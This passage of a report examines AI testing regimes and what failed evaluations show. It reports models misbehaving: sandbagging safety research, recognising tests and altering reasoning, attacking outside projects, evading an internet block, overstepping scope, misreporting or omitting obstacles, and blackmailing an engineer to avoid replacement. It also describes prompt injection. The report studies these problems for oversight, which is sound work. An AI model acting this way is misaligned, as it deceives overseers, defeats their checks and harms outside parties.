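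Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that conclusion. The office does not have to approve the report, so the model can go on sale without a licence. The Commission's powers apply mostly after release. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Before making a request, it can talk to the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. If the developer refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

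Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement and, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the AI Office a larger role in it. The Commission can also act against developers that have not signed the Code, because its powers come from the Act.

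### China's numerical pass marks

China sets numerical requirements. They first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has built on that document since November 1, 2025. The standard applies to companies that offer the public services for generating text, images, audio or video with AI, and mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules from 2023, providers of such services need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the authorities.

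Testing starts with the training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) bars a company from using any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering the data, the company must check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand and at least a tenth of all the data by software. At least 96% of the data checked by hand and 98% of the data checked by software must be acceptable.

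To test the model's answers, the company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
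| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. People find 906 of 1,000 answers acceptable, and software accepts 912 of another 1,000, so the chatbot passes both checks. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it refuses 18 of 300 harmless questions, and the limit is 15. The standard counts the result as "non-compliant" because a model must meet every required item. The company might then retrain the chatbot to be less cautious. If it now refuses only 12 harmless questions but only 283 of the questions it should refuse, it fails again. The limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

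The largest bank covers 31 types of risk, but for 14 of them, including defamation and breaches of privacy, it needs only 20 questions on each. If the bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten on each of these risks. A model could therefore get every question wrong on nine of the 14 and still reach the 90% pass mark, provided it made hardly any other mistakes. The bank of questions that a model should refuse would not reveal this, since it has to cover only the other 17 risks.

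Much of the standard is about politics. The 17 risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography and discrimination. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A pass is therefore partly evidence that the model talks about politics the way the Chinese government wants. It provides little evidence about dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control, which are the main focus of the developers' own policies and the EU's Code.

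The main test applies to the model's output before filtering, so a company cannot pass just by adding a filter to a bad model. The standard also requires the company to monitor what users type. The company must assess the model again after an important update.

The standard sets no penalty for failure, and the "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. It has force because officials can use it during filing to judge whether a service may open to the public. Its translators at CSET doubt how far anyone can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

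### The American government as a purchaser

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees American federal agencies, sets rules for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as a benefits decision or a medical diagnosis. The rules do not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing requirement.

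An agency often buys a system without seeing the code, the model or the training data. It must then test the system from outside, for example by sending it questions and examining the answers, or by giving the seller test data and obtaining the results. The agency also has to write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment and can comment but cannot stop the deployment. A named official then signs to accept the risk.

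The memorandum does not set a pass mark or tell agencies to set one. Its firmest rule requires agencies to safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with the required practices, which include testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed these practices. An agency that tests a system and records a poor result has still carried out the required testing. The agency decides what level of performance is appropriate, but if a system is "not performing at an appropriate level", it needs a plan to stop using the system until the problem is solved. It must give the system up if it cannot reduce the risks properly.

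Agencies can avoid these requirements in several ways. An agency can run a small, temporary pilot if its chief AI officer certifies it. It can also decide in writing that a system isn't high-impact, even if the system belongs to a category the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would make people less safe overall, weaken their rights, or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, likewise lets agencies either follow the practices for high-impact hiring tools or request a waiver.

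Agencies seem to use waivers rarely. FedScoop, a government technology news site, found that most agencies did not mention any in their published lists of AI systems. The Department of Energy, one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that draws lessons from documents, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Most systems may comply, but agencies may also be reporting incompletely or avoiding the high-impact label, since low-impact systems do not need waivers. The lists alone do not show which of these explains the small number.

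The memorandum binds only agencies. A person who loses a benefit because of a badly tested program cannot sue under it, though other laws may help. It also does not stop the developer from selling the same program elsewhere. But a purchaser as large as the federal government can affect what developers build by refusing to use a product.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed the risk of catastrophe. The act defines catastrophe partly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It does not forbid the release of a model that failed a test. But a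 developer that has promised in its framework not to release such a model would break the law by releasing it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Such a violation is harder to prove when the promise is vague.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed that ban and made the act similar to California's, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

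Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers, who often buy AI systems, to use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. A program can be unlawful to use even if it passed all its maker's tests. The Act does not require any testing, but an employer that tests a program before using it helps protect itself against claims.

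### What government testers can block

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AISI both test advanced models, in some cases before release. They get early access by agreement with the developers. Neither had the power to block a release when it was set up. They can tell a developer what they found, advise their governments and publish some results.

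OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards even though the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's exercises, and AISI could not have blocked the release. A developer that dislikes a tester's findings could also refuse the tester early access to its next model, although doing so would probably attract attention. That possibility gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

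The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than CAISI and AISI. The Act allows the Commission to demand access to a model, evaluate it, and restrict it if the evaluation reveals a serious risk, even if the developer disagrees. But it normally does so after the model goes on sale, whereas CAISI and AISI may see a model while there is still time to change it.

### Where a failed test has legal force

| Regime | Who tests, and when | Criterion | What follows a failure |
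|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider, before sale or first use | Thresholds the provider sets beforehand | No lawful release until repaired; after release, repair, withdrawal, disabling or recall |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, before release | For signatories of the Code, risk tiers they define themselves | Signatories must make the risk acceptable before proceeding; the Commission can restrict or recall any such model |
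| China, public generative AI services | The company, before launch and after important updates | 90% acceptable answers, 95% correct refusals, at most 5% wrong refusals | The service is non-compliant, which endangers its filing |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | The agency, before deployment | No fixed pass mark | The agency must stop non-compliant use, unless it has a waiver or the use is a pilot |
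| California; New York from January 2027 | Large developers, before or at release | The developer's own published framework | Disclosure, with penalties for breaking the framework |
| Illinois, AI in employment | No compulsory test | No discriminatory effect | The employer is liable if the system discriminates |
| CAISI and the UK's AISI | Government testers, by agreement | None that binds the developer | Advice and sometimes publication |

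A failed test has the clearest legal consequence under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but those do not apply until the end of 2027. EU law already lets the Commission intervene over the most capable models, but it must show that a risk is serious, and a missed score alone is not enough. In China, a failure matters if officials insist on the standard when they review a filing. Under M-25-21, a failure is an internal matter for the agency. In California, and soon in New York, a developer can generally release a model that did badly in testing if the developer reports its assessment truthfully and its own framework permits the release.

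The regimes also differ on failed systems that a company uses only internally. China's standard covers only services for the public, so a company could keep using a non-compliant chatbot among its own staff. The EU's Code also applies to development and internal use. California's act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but it lets them decide which of those risks to accept.

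## How much does a passed or failed test show?

A test result depends on luck and on how the testers set up the test, as well as on the system itself. For example, a model that misbehaves only occasionally may happen to behave well throughout a test. The effect of the set-up is much harder to estimate than the effect of luck, which anyone can calculate. Laws and contracts nevertheless attach consequences to a test result as if it described the system alone.

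### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose a system misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and it passes the acceptance test if it doesn't misbehave in any of *n* runs. If the runs are independent, the system passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a purchaser would be happy with a system that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs but not with one that misbehaves in 1%, a test of 300 runs can lead to the wrong decision about either system. It would accept the worse system with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, and reject the better one about 26% of the time.

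Changing the rule usually reduces one kind of mistake at the cost of the other, but a longer test can reduce both:

| Rule | Chance of accepting the bad system (1%) | Chance of rejecting the good system (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| No misbehaviour in 300 runs | 5% | 26% |
| At most one case in 300 runs | 20% | 4% |
| No misbehaviour in 300 runs, with one retest allowed | 10% | 7% |
| No misbehaviour in 300 runs, with five attempts allowed | 22% | 0.1% |
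| At most three cases in 1,000 runs | 1% | 2% |

The chance that a system that passed is good depends partly on how many of the systems taking the test are good, so the 5% in the first row does not mean that this chance is 95%. Suppose 100 systems take the test, 90 of them bad and ten good. About four of the bad ones and seven of the good ones will pass, so more than a third of the accepted systems will be bad.

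The rarer the misbehaviour has to be, the more runs a test needs. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without misbehaviour make any rate above 3/*n* unlikely, so 300 clean runs are reasonable evidence for a rate below 1%. Evidence for a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and for one below one in a million, about 3 million. Even the good system in the table would misbehave a thousand times a day if it handled a million requests a day. Repeated runs are therefore a poor way to rule out a very rare disaster.

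Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra show the value of running a test many times. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

### Retesting and choosing among checkpoints

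The bad system has about a 95% chance of failing any one attempt. It has about a 78% chance of failing five independent attempts in a row, so it passes at least once about 22% of the time. A developer that keeps rerunning a failed test will eventually get a pass from almost any system that sometimes behaves well for 300 runs.

Choosing among checkpoints has the same effect. If a developer runs a 300-run test on twenty checkpoints that each misbehave in 1% of runs, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes without misbehaving. That checkpoint is no better than the others. The developer could truthfully report its 300 clean runs, but a purchaser who didn't know about the other nineteen checkpoints would take this as much stronger evidence than it is. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing a checkpoint with one set of tests and then giving it a single acceptance test with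 fresh cases. A bad checkpoint then has only its original 5% chance of passing.

A rerun of the same checkpoint should add to the earlier evidence, not replace it. If a system fails four 300-run tests and passes a fifth, it has misbehaved at least four times in 1,500 runs, an observed rate of at least 0.27%. A purchaser who wanted a rate no higher than 0.1% should not be reassured by the last 300 runs.

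Some retests are reasonable. One retest cuts the good system's risk of rejection from 26% to 7%, and a purchaser may accept a higher risk of taking a bad system in return. The parties should agree on retests before the first attempt, and the record should include every attempt. Repeating a test that was run incorrectly is also reasonable. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. But a developer that looks for such mistakes only after a bad result will miss the ones that raised its scores.

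These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't if the model fails the same test question every time. If the developer trains the model on the failed questions until it passes, the pass may show only that the model has learned those questions.

Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. A model that resists 99% of attacks has only about a 5% chance of withstanding 300 independent ones, so a model passes some safeguard tests only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are more useful than the success rate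 of a single attack to a purchaser whose system reads strangers' emails all day.

### When the test differs from the work

The formula gives the chance that a system with a known rate of misbehaviour in the test will pass, but the rate in real use may be quite different. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. Customers may also use the model in ways the testers never thought of.

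To get closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex and made GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them from the same point. Software monitors looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. They flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. A short acceptance test would rarely have revealed this difference. At those rates, Astra would complete 300 tasks without a serious flag about 83% of the time, and Sol about 67%.

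Even this method has gaps. OpenAI's own engineers don't use the model the way its customers do, and the monitors may miss things. A language model also had to simulate the tools' responses, because Astra did not always take the same steps as the original model. When OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real record from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

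The length of a test matters too, because even many short tests can miss trouble that starts only after several hours. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after seeing serious misbehaviour. It turned the failures into new tests and found that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in practice. It concluded that a test should match the kind and length of work that the model will do.

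The tested version may also differ from the released one. AISI found a weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim. The fix may well have worked, but AISI's earlier tests could not show this because they covered the safeguards before the change.

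Some failures are too rare, or depend on circumstances too unusual, for a fixed set of tests to find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in early December 2026, describes using AI agents as auditors to search for such failures. An auditor changes the task or the environment, watches how the model responds, and adjusts its next attempt. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. This search shows what a model can do wrong, but not how often it would do so in deployment, because the auditor keeps looking until it finds something.

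### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A dangerous model can look safe simply because testers limited its computing power. Testers usually set a limit for each task, and AISI found that raising it changes both the model's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that seems unable to break into a network might succeed for an attacker who gives it more computing power.

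Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has the same effect. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when told to, and could evade monitors built to detect it. The finding does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to.

OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra worked poorly on some safety research, though nobody had told it to. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. The researchers then gave it matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others, according to OpenAI's account quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained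 no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that Astra did this strategically. He suggests that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation. But whatever the motive, the test score is lower than the model's ability.

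AISI had also looked for this kind of problem in Astra, using tests described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). In these tests, a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI found no unprompted sabotage. That result and OpenAI's can both be right, because a model can do a job badly without visibly sabotaging it. But anyone who concluded from AISI's result that Astra could be relied on for safety research would have been wrong.

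Evaluators can also disagree about whether a model is holding back. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. But the results may also differ because the evaluators used different tests, and a model can improve at some biological tasks while getting worse at others. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would need to find a way of prompting the model that reliably raised the low scores.

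### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness was already a concern in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model showed it had recognised a test about 13% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, it mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests could explain only part of its improvement. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges the same concern about OpenAI and Apollo's experiments on reducing scheming.

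Models can learn to reason about how they are being graded or watched without developers deliberately teaching them to. OpenAI found that its models from o3 onwards did this increasingly during some of their reinforcement learning, even when the training was meant to improve their capabilities. A model rewarded for high scores may learn that thinking about the grading helps.

Test results can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs in deployment but recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 0.5% of test runs, so its chance of completing 300 of them without misbehaving is about 22%, compared with 5% if it recognised none. If it recognises every test, it always passes, however many runs there are.

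Apollo's 10,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra were enough to measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.17% quite precisely, but references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

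GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", according to OpenAI's summary, which thezvi quotes. OpenAI also said the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Thezvi infers that equal scores mean developers are falling behind, because tests become more misleading as models improve. He also expects later Astra models to recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. One comparison between two models is weak evidence for that forecast, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the new model's scores than the old one's.

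His inference is less safe because awareness does not always make models behave better. In its December post, OpenAI warned that a model which recognises a test may lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave. It added that more capable models notice inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and contrived obstacles more easily, so a test may no longer seem realistic to the next generation of models.

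The post drew on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared a test of whether models respect warnings such as "access denied" with similar situations in real, anonymised Codex sessions. Contrary to what many people expected, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. References to being tested also appeared far more often in the test, in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

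The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

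Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate for each. A developer choosing between two versions needs to know only which one does better. The wrong rates are a particular problem for acceptance testing, because a criterion such as "respects 95% of warnings" depends on the rate.

Testers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, so they may miss it if the model doesn't mention it. This method is also becoming less reliable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in one set of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was instructed to do this, the result doesn't show that it hides its thoughts on its own initiative.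 But it does mean that a chain of thought with no mention of a test is weaker evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

### What AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra showed

GPT-6 Astra did very well in one test of whether it stays within its task and badly in another. OpenAI designed the first test after the attack on Hugging Face. It took some very hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and showed little about other tasks.

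The second was AISI's test for unauthorised supply-chain attacks on outside software projects. Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs Astra first invented identities or made honest contributions to a project to gain the developers' trust.

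The frequency depended heavily on the instructions. In the system card, OpenAI counted 60 out of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was allowed, and 2 out of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later that month. With about 500 runs, such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the set-up or the way of counting probably differed. Neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

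Clear instructions greatly reduced the attacks but didn't eliminate them. At a rate of 2 attacks in 500 runs, Astra would still complete a 300-run test without an attack about 30% of the time. A developer that ran only that test might conclude that the instructions had solved the problem.

Astra does not seem to have overlooked the limits of its task. AISI studied its reasoning in a group of runs that were more likely to lead to such behaviour, and the reasoning addressed those limits in every run. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

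Astra also often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to a real target. AISI could not yet say how much this influenced Astra, but noted that models from other developers had acted outside their limits after wrongly deciding that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that attacks whatever it believes is simulated is therefore still dangerous if it is sometimes wrong.

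AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour outside a simulation, when AI agents also acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in 2026. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. According to Willison, most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one incident, an agent proposed a change to a software project and hid malicious instructions in it, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as play-acting, though Willison does not name Astra among the models involved.

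The test shows less about the product that customers use, because AISI ran it without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Safeguards can change the results considerably. In another set of OpenAI's tests, which simulated ordinary office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as unauthorised payments, in 18.8% of cases. That fell to 8.0% with its default instructions about when to ask the user for approval. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Nobody can calculate from the 29.2% how often the complete Astra system would attack an outside project. AISI would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on to find out.

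The result does show how much depends on those safeguards. Astra would have failed a criterion that required the model alone to stay within its task. If the criterion applied to the whole system, the system would remain unproven until someone tested the safeguards against a model that behaves like this. A company that wants to run Astra with fewer restrictions, or in its own hacking exercises, should take the result more seriously than someone who uses the model to write letters.

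### Is a fail stronger evidence than a pass?

If a system must never do something, one genuine failure shows that it doesn't meet the requirement, but no number of clean runs can prove that it does. Capability tests have a similar asymmetry, although in them a high score is the unwelcome result. Breaking into a well-protected network shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that doesn't break in may have lacked time or tools, or may not have tried.

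When the criterion is a rate, a pass can be stronger evidence than a failure. In the test with 300 runs, the good system is about 15 times as likely to pass as the bad one, but the bad system is less than four times as likely to fail as the good one. The good system is even more likely than the bad one to misbehave exactly once (22% compared with 15%). But the bad system is nearly 700 times as likely as the good one to misbehave exactly four times. Developers should therefore publish the number of runs and the number of times the system misbehaved, as well as the verdict.

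This advantage depends on a fair test, and most of the faults described above weaken a pass more than a fail. Repeated attempts, weak efforts to bring out a model's abilities and deliberate underperformance in capability tests all make a dangerous system more likely to pass. None of them is a reason to discount an attack that the testers saw. A failure also leaves much more to examine than a clean run does, because people can use the record to find out what the model did and whether the test was at fault.

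A fail shows much less if the test was broken, if the model misunderstood its purpose, or if the testers removed a safeguard that the released system will always have. In the study of warnings, all six models looked worse in the test than they were at work, so this can happen on a large scale. But a developer that suspects such an error still has to show it with a better test, rather than assume that the system would have passed.

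A pass deserves most confidence when the developer set the criterion and the number of attempts in advance, tested the version it will release on work like the customer's, and did enough runs given how serious the harm could be. There should also be evidence that the model did not behave differently because it recognised the test, for example from suppressing that recognition or comparing the results with real use. Most of these conditions are achievable for a program that sorts scans. With the latest general-purpose models, the evidence about test recognition is the hardest to get, and Apollo's conclusion about its own 10,000 runs suggests that testers cannot yet count on getting it.

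## What has happened to models that failed?

Five cases are documented well enough to trace from the test to what happened to the system afterward. Not all are failures in the strict sense, since one model passed its tests but went wrong in use, and another had abilities its developer considered too dangerous for general release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do harder jobs in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help, and tested it internally before a launch planned for October 2026. OpenAI had announced the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, that September as the company's "most aligned model", and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

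The new version was worse in that respect. According to Digital Trends, it continued without permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Mint reports that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, including giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. If a model deletes the wrong files and then gives a false account of its actions, the user may not know that there is anything to restore.

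Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety and alignment work as a trade-off. The model's greater persistence could conflict with staying within scope. If a model needs a file in a locked folder, stopping at once may look lazy, but getting around the lock is clearly overstepping. Training that rewards a model for finishing the job can push it from stopping towards getting around the lock.

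OpenAI itself decided to drop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed this on September 28. It gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The company was also dealing with a September 20 incident in which an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. Mint reports that the agent was a different model, so the incident was not one of the test failures that led OpenAI to drop the launch, though it may have made the company more cautious.

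Rai reports that, according to Jain, OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for safety and alignment when it releases models to users. This implies a lower bar for internal use, though there is still one. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. A model could therefore be good enough for OpenAI's engineers but not for its customers. It is unclear from the reports of the cancellation whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

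OpenAI cancelled the product but continued to work on the underlying model. It planned to look for the cause of the regression while refining the model, and Digital Trends expected this work to influence later versions of GPT-6.

OpenAI also released a cheaper relative, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost immediately. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of test cases, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol. Its failure rate in a stress test of computer use was 4.3%, down from 17.4%. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives lower rates for "Astra", 17.4% on warnings and 2.4% on computer use, which appear to be those of the released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was thus willing to release a model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both tests.

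This suggests that each model had to improve on its own predecessor, although cost and intended use may have mattered too. Sol was better than its predecessor, while GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in important ways. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on these tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it was safer or less safe than the Sol that OpenAI released.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg (2026) does not trace it to GPT-6.1 Astra, and the numbering does not show whether OpenAI trained one from the other. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

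On the two faults that sank GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra is also the only common point of comparison:

| | GPT-6.1 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within scope | More likely to continue without permission | Similar on most alignment tests, particularly those of long tasks with tools |
| Honesty about its work | More deceptive, including about what it had done | More likely to omit known obstacles from its reports |
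| Decision | OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI released the model |

GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, as quoted by thezvi, suggests that the model had no large regression in staying within scope, although this finding covers only "most" tests. Its honesty got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". For example, a model asked to check a program might find that it can't open the database, then report that the program works without mentioning what it couldn't check.

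OpenAI therefore withheld one model partly for dishonesty and released another that was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. There may be a good reason for this. Leaving out an obstacle is often less serious than misreporting an action, and the second model may have done it less often. GPT-6.1 Astra also had the scope problem, and OpenAI may have withheld it because of the two faults together. But OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, since it was raising money and its main rival, Anthropic, was days away from a stock market listing. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same honesty tests to judge whether OpenAI had changed its standard.

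### The early version of Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on simulated tasks in which deceiving people would help the model reach its goal. Anthropic described the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published that May.

Apollo found that the checkpoint deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the model tried to write a program that would spread by itself, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but the rate of deception was so high that it advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally". This advice covered use by Anthropic's own staff as well as the public, whereas OpenAI's bar depends on who will use the model.

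Anthropic's testers had seen much the same behaviour. They also found that early versions followed harmful standing instructions far too readily. When told to act as a shopping assistant on the dark web, these versions tried to order fentanyl and stolen identity data. Anthropic concluded that this was partly because its staff had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to teach the model to resist such instructions.

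That mistake probably explains some of what Apollo saw, because a model that takes its instructions too far will also go too far in pursuing a goal they set. It is unlikely to explain everything, because an instruction to reach a goal does not include forging documents or leaving notes for the model's successors.

Apollo could only advise, so the decision was Anthropic's. The company trained the model further after the failed checkpoint, concluded that it had largely dealt with the problem, and soon released the model as Claude Opus 4, on May 22, 2025.

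Anthropic did not make it a priority to have Apollo repeat its full evaluation on the final model, so the public evidence that this version was much less deceptive than the early one Apollo had tested came mainly from Anthropic itself. The company also published unflattering results about the final version. In 84% of runs of a fictional scenario built to leave the model few other options, it tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Because this was a different test from Apollo's, the figure doesn't measure how much the retraining changed the model.

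Many early checkpoints fall short, but this one became known because an outside organisation tested it and Anthropic chose to publish that organisation's advice.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

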